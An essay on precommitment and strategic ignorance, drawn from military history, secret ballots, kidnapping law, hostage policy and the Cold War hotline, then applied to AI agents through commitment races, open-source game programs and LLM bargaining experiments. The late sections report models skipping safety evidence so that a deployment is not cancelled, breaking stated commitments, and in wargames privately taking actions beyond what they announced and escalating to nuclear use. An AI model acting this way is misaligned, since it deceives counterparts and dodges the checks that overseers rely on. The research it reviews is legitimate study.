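Cities could protect the cars by enforcing the rules against jaywalking, but California has restricted such enforcement. Since 2023 its police have been able to stop a jaywalker only if a reasonably careful person would have seen an immediate danger of a collision. That danger will be harder to prove as the cars brake more reliably.

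## Historical and institutional cases of burned bridges, blocked messages and removed powers

In the summer of 1519, Hernán Cortés was on the coast of Mexico with about 500 soldiers and a small fleet. He had defied Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, and some of the governor's supporters planned to take a ship and report him. Cortés punished the plotters and then disabled the fleet. The following year, he told Charles V that he had run the ships aground on the pretext that they were no longer seaworthy. He said his men then gave up hope of leaving. Bernal Díaz, one of his soldiers, claimed decades later that the men had known of the plan and supported it.

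Historians generally think Cortés beached or scuttled the ships and that later writers added the famous fire. He also had a practical reason to get rid of them, because doing so freed the sailors to join his army.

Cortés needed to change the behaviour of his own men. There is no good evidence that the loss of the ships frightened the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, into giving way.

### Why soldiers might want their boats sunk

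An army can gain from losing its retreat even if the enemy never finds out. Suppose each soldier's chance of dying depends on what he and the others do:

| | The others stand | The others run |
|---|---|---|
| **He stands** | 10% | 80% |
| **He runs, and there are boats** | 5% | 30% |
| **He runs, and there are no boats** | 90% | 90% |

If the soldiers have boats, each is safer running whatever the others do, so they all run and 30% die. Sinking the boats makes each soldier safer standing his ground, and only 10% die. Each benefits because his comrades can no longer leave him behind. But if the enemy is so strong that 60% would die even if everyone stood, sinking the boats doubles the deaths.

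In 207 BC, the rebel general Xiang Yu took his men across a river to fight the armies of the Qin dynasty at Julu. He sank the boats, smashed the cooking pots and kept only three days' food. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century later, says he did this to show his men that they had to win or die. They won, but Sima Qian doesn't say that sinking the boats changed what the Qin commanders expected or planned.

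In another of Sima Qian's stories, set in 204 BC, the general Han Xin lined up his troops with their backs to a river. The opposing army laughed, taking this for a beginner's mistake, and left its fortifications to attack. Han Xin's men held out while a hidden detachment captured the enemy's camp. He explained afterwards that his troops were poorly trained and would have run if they could. The enemy advanced when it saw that they had no retreat, rather than backing off as in the model of burning a bridge.

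In 1592 the Korean general Sin Rip also fought with a river behind him. The Japanese destroyed his army, and he died. He may have wanted open ground for his cavalry as much as he wanted to stop his men from running. The Roman emperor Julian burned most of his fleet on the Tigris in 363, partly to keep it from the Persians. His army then had to retreat on foot, short of food, and he died on the way.

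We know about these failures because one man was an emperor and the other's defeat opened the road to Seoul. Lesser commanders who lost this way may have left no record, so we can't use famous cases to estimate how often the tactic works. The explanations are also suspect, because Cortés wanted to impress a king and Sima Qian was describing the thoughts of people he had never met. The stories are still good evidence that commanders sometimes cut off their own retreat and that people long ago understood why it might help.

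Forces too small to win are stronger examples of an effect on the enemy's expectations. Schelling argued that a government strengthens its commitment to fight by stationing a token force where it can't escape. The few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin were in roughly that position, surrounded by East Germany. They couldn't have held the city for long, but an attack on them would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of a war. The Soviet Union never attacked them, as the theory predicts, but Soviet leaders may never have intended to.

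### Leaving the enemy a way out

*The Art of War*, the ancient Chinese treatise attributed to Sun Tzu, advises a general to leave a surrounded army an outlet. Closing the last gap removes the enemy's means of retreat, so the trapped soldiers will fight when they might have run.

Schelling applied the same idea to nuclear deterrence, arguing that an enemy with no tolerable alternative may react "like a trapped lion". A threat of all-out retaliation against any attack, however small, has a similar fault, because an enemy that decides to attack anyway has every reason to start with the largest attack it can make.

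Sun Tzu advises a surrounded general to block any way out that the enemy has left open. Du Mu's ninth-century commentary on *The Art of War* gives the example of the general Gao Huan. In 532 a much larger army surrounded Gao Huan but left openings in its line. He filled them with oxen and donkeys roped together, and his men, seeing no escape, broke through the enemy's ranks.

An army may leave a gap in an encirclement so that it can kill the enemy as they flee. The Mongols are said to have done this at Mohi in 1241, when they surrounded a Hungarian camp, left one side open and killed the Hungarians as they fled. Once soldiers learn that a gap may be a trap, it gives them less reason to stop fighting, so a general who wants the tactic to work again has to let some of them escape.

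### Voters who cannot prove how they voted

A secret ballot takes away a voter's power to prove how they voted. Schelling pointed out that the secrecy must be compulsory. If voters could choose to show their ballots, a landlord could order his tenants to do so and treat a refusal as a vote for the other side. When nobody can show a ballot, the landlord can still evict tenants or pay them, but he can't make either depend on how each one voted, so threats and bribes are useless.

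Ballot secrecy depends on the details of the procedure. Parties in nineteenth-century Germany often printed their own ballot papers, and voters had to get one from a candidate or his agents. In France before 1913, officials could often identify a vote by the paper's thickness, colour or size. The usual remedy is a single official paper that lists every candidate, which Australia introduced in 1856.

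Chile adopted a secret ballot in May 1958. Until then, a voter had to ask for a particular party's ballot. Many farm workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on a landlord's estate under long-term arrangements. A 2006 draft of Baland and Robinson's *Land and Power* describes how large landlords taught their workers to sign their names, because only literate people could register, and then went with them to vote. Life on an estate was usually better than the alternatives, so expulsion was a serious threat.

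That threat also made votes cheaper for landlords to obtain. In the economists' model, landlords already pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, because the fear of losing a good job makes people work harder. The same fear can make them vote as instructed, so a landlord can obtain their votes for less than a party would have to pay the workers directly.

Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, tested what happened when landlords could no longer see how people voted. They compared 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities, chiefly in the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965. The right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with fewer inquilinos than the median, and by 30.3 points in those with more. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the loss of control over inquilinos lowered the right's share by about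 14 points in the municipalities with more of them.

In a more detailed analysis, Baland and Robinson controlled for each municipality's lasting political leanings. In 1957, an increase of 0.14 inquilinos per voter was associated with a right-wing vote share about 6 percentage points higher. By 1965 the relationship had disappeared. The result was similar when they used the number of inquilinos in 1935, which later elections couldn't have affected.

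Baland and Robinson's comparison relies on assumptions about how many inquilinos voted, because they had no record of it. In the 2006 draft, the estimates were weaker when each province could follow its own trend, and the results for the 1961 election were less conclusive. A new centrist party, the Christian Democrats, also grew quickly in these years and appealed to rural voters. It might have taken rural votes from the right even if landlords could still see the ballots, although the landlords would presumably have resisted.

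Land prices provide a separate test, because an estate that no longer comes with votes should be worth less. Bellemare, in *Land and Politics*, quotes Baland and Robinson's follow-up study, which found that the secret ballot lowered prices by about 26% in areas where most workers depended on landlords in this way. Part of the fall could reflect fear that newly independent voters would support land reform. The secret ballot would have caused that fear too, but 26% would then overstate what the votes themselves had been worth.

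A secret ballot hides how people voted but not whether they voted. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) examined newspaper reports from New York State and found that after the secret ballot arrived, parties stopped paying people to vote for them and started paying opponents to stay at home. Voters can also reveal their choice by photographing a marked ballot with a phone. Italy banned phones from polling booths in 2008.

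Employers sometimes protect their staff in a similar way. Schelling's 1956 essay mentions police officers with numbered traffic tickets that they can't erase. Once an officer has written down the licence number, the driver has nothing to gain by threatening him. A time lock on a bank vault protects the manager from a robber only if the robber knows about it. For the same reason, some trucks carried signs saying that the driver couldn't control the alarm and lock. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors couldn't change a grade once they had recorded it, so students had less reason to pressure them.

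### Families who cannot pay a ransom

Schelling suggested that the law could require the immediate confinement of a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper could not reach anyone who would pay the ransom. He admitted that this might be impractical. Like any blocked channel, it would deter only kidnappers who knew about it beforehand.

Italy's Law 82 of March 1991 allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim and the victim's immediate family. The family could still receive the demand but would struggle to pay it. Kidnappers relied on the fact that most families would choose to pay, so the law had to take that choice away from the family.

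Kidnapping almost disappeared in Italy, but most of the fall came too early for the law to have caused it. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, counted 511 kidnappings for ransom from 1974 to 1984, or about 46 a year, and only 102 in the following ten years. Even if all 102 had come before the law, the rate would have been about 17 a year, little more than a third of the earlier rate. Some prosecutors had also been freezing families' money case by case since the 1970s, so comparing the years before and after the law is even less informative.

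The 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, was probably responsible for about two thirds of the kidnappings, and by then many of its gangs had moved into the cocaine trade, which was safer and paid better. Barbieri and Mete see the asset freeze and the drug trade as only parts of the explanation and give more weight to politics and policing. Parties came under growing pressure to protect victims' lives, and the authorities sometimes disagreed about how to handle a case.

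The official count of kidnappings may also have become less complete. A family that expects the state to freeze its money has a reason not to call the police, and may pay the ransom with money borrowed from friends or cash held abroad. A kidnapping that ends in a quick payment might then never appear in the figures.

A freeze that deters kidnappers can still harm the people they do take. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon conclude in *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less common but may affect how many victims die and how long captivity lasts. In Barbieri and Mete's data, 79 of 654 victims (about 12%) died. A law that halved kidnappings would reduce deaths only if the share of victims who died stayed below about 24%.

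Kidnappers do seem to respond to incentives. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) reports that deaths in Italian kidnappings became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose, since killing the hostage then added less to the punishment. The trend reversed after Italy also raised the penalty for murder. These findings concern prison sentences, not frozen money, but they are another reason it is hard to isolate the effect of the 1991 law.

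### Governments that refuse to make concessions

The United States has said since the 1970s that it will not make concessions to terrorists who take hostages. Britain has a similar policy. Several other European governments have reportedly paid ransoms, though they usually deny it.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, which suggests that refusing concessions should protect people. But Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, found no sign that kidnappers took a disproportionate number of citizens from countries that paid. Hostages from countries that refused did much worse. Jihadist groups freed about eight in ten of their hostages from the European Union,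 compared with one in four Americans.

Both findings could be right if kidnappers often take whichever foreigner they can find. Suppose half the foreigners in a region come from countries that pay $4 million and half from countries that pay nothing. A kidnapper who can't tell them apart expects an average of $2 million per hostage. Every ransom then makes the region more dangerous for all foreigners, and a government that refuses to pay does little to protect its own citizens from capture. If kidnappers can check passports first, refusing to pay should protect those citizens better.

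The gap in survival is harder to interpret. Some groups, such as Islamic State, had political reasons to kill Americans, so paying ransoms might not have saved every hostage, but it probably made some difference.

A policy of refusal is also a weaker handicap than a frozen bank account, because a government can change its mind. In 2014 the United States released five Taliban prisoners in exchange for a captured soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. The next year it made clear that it didn't intend to prosecute families who paid ransoms. A kidnapper who knows this has less reason to believe that nobody will pay to free an American.

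### A line between Washington and Moscow

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct communications link, which opened that August. Schelling was among the people who had suggested one. If being hard to reach protects people from threats, the crisis might have led the two countries to talk less.

The crisis had shown how slow their communications were. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode an important message that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, sent on 26 October. Before President Kennedy replied, Moscow broadcast a second message with tougher terms. Khrushchev later announced that he would withdraw the missiles, and he chose to do this by radio partly because the usual channels were too slow.

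On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal would mean, but Soviet submarine commanders later said that the explanation had never reached them. B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, and an officer on board later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare it, although other accounts differ.

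The submarine's isolation gave the Soviet side no advantage. The destroyers' crews thought the submarine's captain would understand the signal, and they didn't know about the torpedo, so they had no reason to hold back. As in the model of a threat sent over an unreliable channel, being unreachable doesn't deter an opponent who thinks the message will arrive.

Cutting contact would have done little to protect either government from threats, because each could see the other's missiles and hear a threat over the radio. They would have lost the chance to explain an accident or withdraw a commitment in time. They faced the same danger as the buyer and seller whose binding letters cross, but with millions of lives at stake instead of a sale, even a small chance of error makes a reliable channel worth having.

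President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in this way during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, he told the Soviets that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help it and not to join the war. Soviet commanders would otherwise have had to guess the purpose of the flights.

The Washington-Moscow hotline was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone that people often imagine. The two governments preferred writing because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or answer too quickly. This meant giving up the ability to argue in real time, though they could still send warnings.

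## Artificial agents that could limit what they know

Johnson could tell Moscow where his aircraft were going, but nobody in Moscow could check what he was thinking. A software agent might let a rival come closer to checking. It might show the rival its code, rewrite the code so that it can't back down, or prove that it never read a message, and each of these would make a handicap easier to believe in.

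Short programs can choose their moves by reading each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what happens when any two of eight such programs play each other. Modern AI agents are much harder to read, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. A rival also has to believe that an agent is running the code it shows. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists this as an obstacle to its own proposal.

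It is still an assumption that an agent could bind itself permanently by rewriting its code. Its owner may have kept a backup, and restoring it would undo the commitment.

Proving ignorance is also mostly theoretical so far. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models agents that can learn something and then credibly forget it. One copy of an agent could examine a secret inside sealed hardware that certifies which program ran, report only whether the secret is worth buying, and then be erased. This would help someone selling information, since buyers normally can't judge it without seeing it and needn't pay once they have seen it. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that designers can build forgetful agents on purpose, and includes a game in which giving one player a perfect memory hurts both players.

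Telling an agent to act as if it didn't know something is a poor substitute for actual ignorance. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026), models played characters who couldn't have learned a particular fact that the models themselves had read. When the experimenters changed that fact to point to a different place, the characters became 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to search there. Such a model can be reliably ignorant of a fact only if it never receives it.

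### The commitment race

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced agents might rush to bind themselves before they had thought enough. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about.

Suppose Row is such an agent and works out that Column has irrevocably committed to going straight. Row then does best to swerve. Column can foresee this, so it has a reason to commit. Row can protect itself only by committing before it learns what Column has done. Row might learn this just by thinking carefully about Column, so Row, like Column, has a reason to commit before thinking very much.

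Whether one agent commits "before" another depends on how much each knows about the other when it commits, not necessarily on clock time. An agent could predict what a rival will do and yield to a commitment the rival hasn't made yet.

Both agents may then commit to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo imagines two that each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. Suppose two such agents, Row and Column, are dividing 100 units of computing power. Row can use all 100 but Column can use only 50, and both get nothing if they fight. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives each 50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, so Row gets 67 and Column gets 33. If Row has committed to the second standard and Column to the first, they demand 117 units in total, and each sees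 the other as the bully.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this. He replies that they might foresee it and still commit too early, because each gains by committing before the other even though both would gain by waiting. He also accepts that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but thinks software agents might make harsher and more believable commitments and have less reason to worry about their reputations. He isn't certain the problem is a big one.

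The earlier model of simultaneous commitment in Chicken supports only part of his argument, because the drivers' average payoff never fell below the 2 that each could get by giving way. For the average outcome to be catastrophic, the agents must also misjudge each other, as the two agents with different ideas of fairness did. That could easily happen if different developers built them.

### Refusing to model the rival

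An agent that yields only to commitments it knows about could try to avoid learning about them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, originally argued that an agent could easily resist a rival's influence just by not simulating the rival until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

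In Chicken, if Row refuses to look, Column can no longer force Row to swerve. But if neither driver models the other and both randomise, they sometimes crash, and their combined payoff averages 5.33, compared with 6 when one driver knowingly gives way.

Column may also predict that Row will refuse to look and commit anyway. If Row doesn't look and swerves two thirds of the time, Column gets 8/3 whether it commits to going straight or swerves. If Row does look, Column gets 4 by committing. So if Column even slightly doubts that Row will refuse to look, committing is better. A Row who expects this does best to swerve, and gets 2, the same as if it had looked.

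Row may also have already worked out its rival's commitment, and an agent can't simply decide not to know something. Deleting the conclusion might work, but an agent that still has the rival's code can reach it again. Forgetting would also come too late if the rival has already committed, just as it is too late to leave town once the extortionist has posted the threat.

The revised version of the April 2025 argument makes the more modest claim that a small overlap between two commitments needn't escalate into disaster. For example, the agents dividing the computing power could adopt a rule that if their demands add up to more than 100, each gives up the excess. Row would then get 50, Column would get 33, and 17 units would go unused. Neither could gain by inflating its demand, because each gets only what the other's demand leaves. But they would have to adopt the rule before making their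 commitments.

### Updateless agents

An *updateless agent* follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. If Row is such an agent and discovers that Column has committed to going straight, Row still follows the policy that would have looked best beforehand, rather than swerving just because 2 is better than 0. That policy might be to go straight even against a committed driver, because a Column who predicted this would have had no reason to commit.

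This lets an agent read about its rival without being controlled by what it reads, so it has nothing to unlearn. But its choice now depends on its original beliefs. Suppose Row initially believes that Column will predict Row's policy and give way with probability r, and will otherwise go straight whatever happens. Resisting brings 4r on average and yielding brings 2, so Row resists if r is above 1/2. If Column starts with the same belief about Row, both resist and crash.

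Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Agents therefore have a reason to do it early, but they can't work out every consequence of their policies first. They still have to decide how long to think before fixing a policy, so updatelessness alone doesn't end the race to commit first.

### Commitments that depend on the other's commitment

An agent could instead bind itself to a rule that depends on what the other agent has bound itself to do. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea back to Schelling's 1956 essay. Such a rule is especially useful in the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, where two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Committing unconditionally to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player would still defect.

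In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and a player who switches to a defecting program gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. However, the program also defects against one that behaves identically but has an extra blank line in its code.

A later program, by Caspar Oesterheld, avoids this weakness. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what that program does against it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one level cooperates unconditionally and all the levels above copy it, so they always cooperate, even if different people wrote them. A program that always defects against it would get 5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.2 on average, less than the 3 from cooperation.

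Two drivers in Chicken could use similar programs, each written to swerve only if the other would, so that both swerve and get 3 each. But if Column has already bound itself to go straight and Row reads Column's program before writing its own, Row still does best to swerve. The programs also don't settle what counts as a fair deal. If Row's program is written to accept no less than 67 units of computing power and Column's no less than 50, each will correctly predict that the other won't agree.

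*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls the problem of predicting which equilibrium players will choose unsolved and arguably unsolvable, and favours changes that help both sides however the game turns out. One such change is to give an agent a *surrogate goal*. Suppose a company's agent will make concessions to prevent a rival from deleting the company's data. The company could build the agent to care just as much about a worthless decoy file. The rival could then get the same concessions by threatening the decoy. If talks failed and the rival carried out the threat, the company would lose nothing of value.

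*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that a surrogate goal, unlike a vow never to give in, doesn't harm the other player. The other player still has to believe that the agent cares about the decoy, and the company still makes the concessions if the threat works.

### Revealing secrets only to those who are bound

Two sides may also fail to agree because one has a secret that it can't safely reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which A and B dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 10 by going to war, and B wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. A thinks B is three times as likely to be weak as strong, and makes a single offer.

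A weak B would accept 20 of the territory, but a strong B would need 60. Offering 20 brings A an average of 65, while offering 60 brings only 40, so A offers 20 and a strong B fights. From that war, A expects 20 and B expects 60. If they settled instead, with A keeping 30 and B getting 70, each would be 10 better off.

B could let inspectors see how strong its army is, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose that if A attacked this point, A would gain 10 and B would lose 20, and that A wouldn't risk the attack without knowing where the point was. After an inspection, A would offer B 60 and then attack, leaving B with 40. B therefore refuses the inspection and they go to war.

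DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that reveals B's secret only if A's program binds A to offer 70 and not to attack. They prove that when all players have such programs, any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they could expect while the others were punishing them. The solution also avoids the Hirshleifer effect, because the players agree on what to do with the information before they receive it.

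They also give a version in which the programs simulate each other, so their code needn't match. Each program sometimes cooperates without checking the other, which a rival could exploit. If each program does this 1% of the time, the rival can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game, according to their formula.

Showing the program could reveal the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they could inspect each other and report only what the programs allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Separately trained agents might also fail to understand each other's commitments unless their developers had cooperated. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions were transparent enough for their method. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*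 (2025) also objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Recent experiments use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, as players. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether such models could understand 239 strategies written in Python by asking them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct, and still got 84% right after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

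They then had agents based on Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. Each pairing played ten matches, with ten separate runs, and before writing a new program each agent could read its opponent's last one. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

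The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents kept reacting to what their opponents had done, and judges classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one, so the decline wasn't strategic ignorance. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, simple rules based on past moves worked well enough that programs had little need to analyse code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament between human-written programs in which analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

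That study replaces code with published strategies in ordinary language, which a model interprets. It reports that the same reasoning can lead an agent to defect against an opponent whose strategy is hidden and to cooperate conditionally once it can read that strategy. This suggests that some selfish behaviour in other experiments occurs because agents cannot see what the other player will do. People can also check a prose strategy more easily than code, though two readers may interpret it differently.

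### Agents with more or less information

Several bargaining experiments vary what agents know, but the experimenters decide who gets the information. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer and a seller bargain under one of four information conditions. In one, the seller knows the most the buyer would pay, while the buyer knows only a range for the seller's minimum price. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) sometimes gives one agent extra information without telling the other. Those cases can't show whether ignorance helps an agent by changing its rival's behaviour, because the rival doesn't know that their information differs.

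Agents may also make poor use of what they know. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that informed agents quickly formed accurate beliefs about what their partners wanted, but the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much the agents cared about price. A rival has less to fear from a well-informed agent that bargains like this, so the agent would gain less by refusing the information.

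*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see in four repeated games and reported that longer memories made them less inclined to cooperate. This is some evidence that limiting an agent's knowledge could help, but again the experimenters set the limit.

None of these experiments lets an agent refuse information while a rival watches, as B could in the Copenhagen demand game. The closest is *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), which tested whether four models would inspect a safety report before deploying a system in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and cancelling earned 0. Each model attempted all 900 versions of the task five times. In the versions that made a named report directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet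 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%.

A further test used 50 scenarios, some of them chosen because the models had often skipped the evidence there:

| Model | Looking is free | Looking costs 60 points | Looking is free but creates duties and may delay or cancel the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
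| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |

When looking was free and had no consequences, every model looked every time, as Blackwell's theorem implies they should. When looking could lead to cancellation, o3 usually avoided it. This resembles strategic ignorance because someone else would react to the looking, although that reaction followed a fixed rule and wasn't a rival's strategic choice. When the threat of cancellation was removed but the duty to fix any problem remained, o3 looked 86% of the time, so it seems to have been avoiding the threat more than the duty.

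The models didn't seem to calculate the value of the evidence very carefully. If every problem causes a failure, looking saves 15 points on average when the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 when it is 70%. Yet increasing the chance from 10% to 70% made the models at most 21 percentage points more likely to look. Their explanations usually mentioned expected value, and Tafveez's classifier labelled none of those for not looking as strategic ignorance. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, though, and Tafveez found that models often cited probability even when changing it had little effect on their choices.

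Agents can also miss information without meaning to avoid it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions where coding agents would come across them. On one set of programming tasks, in more than 96% of the cases where agents saw a solution and didn't use it, they didn't mention it in their reasoning either. A test of strategic ignorance would therefore need to compare how agents behave when a rival can see whether they look at information and when the rival can't, as Poulsen and Roos did with people.

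### Promises and threats by language models

Artificial agents do not yet reliably keep the commitments they state. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often agents broke commitments made during ten-round games. Llama agents broke 98% of them in a game about sharing a restaurant bill but only 10% in one about a common resource. For Claude agents the figures were 27% and 54%, so agents that mostly keep their commitments in one game may not do so in another. GPT agents contributing to a public good broke 97% of their commitments in the first round and 5% in the last.

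In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats with much higher imaginary stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then privately chose an action that didn't have to match it. Sometimes an accident replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

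The models often reasoned about commitment, and Claude did so explicitly in 85% of its games. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini about half the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at the highest levels they went further than its announcements 60% of the time.

Threats rarely worked. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to the use of weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when losing. Two copies of Claude, which had rated each other's threats as highly credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

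Payne concludes that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict instead of deterring it. That seems right for these games, but one match between two copies of Claude is weak evidence for a general rule. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. The games don't test Schelling's claim about binding commitments, because no player could remove its own option to back down. A fairer test would be to let one model visibly give up that option and see whether its opponent yields.

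GPT-5.2 also became much more aggressive when games had a deadline, winning 75% of them but none of the games without one. An opponent that expected the restraint it had shown without deadlines would have misjudged it badly. But the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so time pressure may not have been the only cause of the change.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

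AI developers might also make agreements with each other, or with the rest of the world, while they are still unsure who will gain most from AI. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *Windfall Clause*, under which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. The threshold might be annual profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output, and 1% is now more than $1 trillion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued for preparing before AI progress speeds up sharply. They thought agreements to share power and resources would be easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

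The Windfall Clause is attractive partly because a company pledges money it will probably never have to pay. Suppose a windfall would require a company to give away $500 billion. If the company thinks it has a 1% chance of earning the windfall, the expected cost of the promise is $5 billion, but at a 30% chance it is $150 billion. A company may accept a $5 billion cost to gain public goodwill or attract staff, but $150 billion is much harder to justify to shareholders.

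An agreement between rival developers works more like the farmers' contract, since each would receive something if the other won. Suppose two developers agree to split a prize of 100 equally, and each values a sum of money at its square root, as the farmers did. Sharing is worth 7.07 to each. Without sharing, a developer with probability p of winning the whole prize has an expected value of 10p, so it should sign if p is below about 71%. Both can therefore benefit from signing even if one is more likely to win. A developer that cares only about the average payout, as investors with many other holdings might, should sign only if p is at most 50%.

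Whether the developers sign a deal depends on how likely each thinks it is to win. If each puts its own chance at 75%, neither will sign, although they can't both be right. People who have staked their careers on a company may well be this confident. A company that privately expects to win also has a reason to claim it is unsure, to negotiate a better deal.

Today's leading developers are probably still uncertain enough to agree among themselves. Several have a realistic chance of leading, and none can be sure that an early lead will last or bring enormous profits. But they already know that they are contenders, while most other companies and countries know that they are not. A country with no leading developer is like the farmer after the forecaster has said that his crop will be lost. It can't offer a share of future winnings, though it may have other things to trade, such as electricity,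 chip-making equipment or access to its market.

Whoever wins must also keep the agreement afterwards. A company could sign a binding contract now, but a court might struggle to enforce it against a company or government that had since become far more powerful. The agreement would be easier to enforce if the parties exchanged shares in their companies at the start, since the winner would then have to take the shares back instead of merely refusing to pay. Even then, a right to profits would give the others little protection if the winner used its AI to gain political or military power without earning much money.
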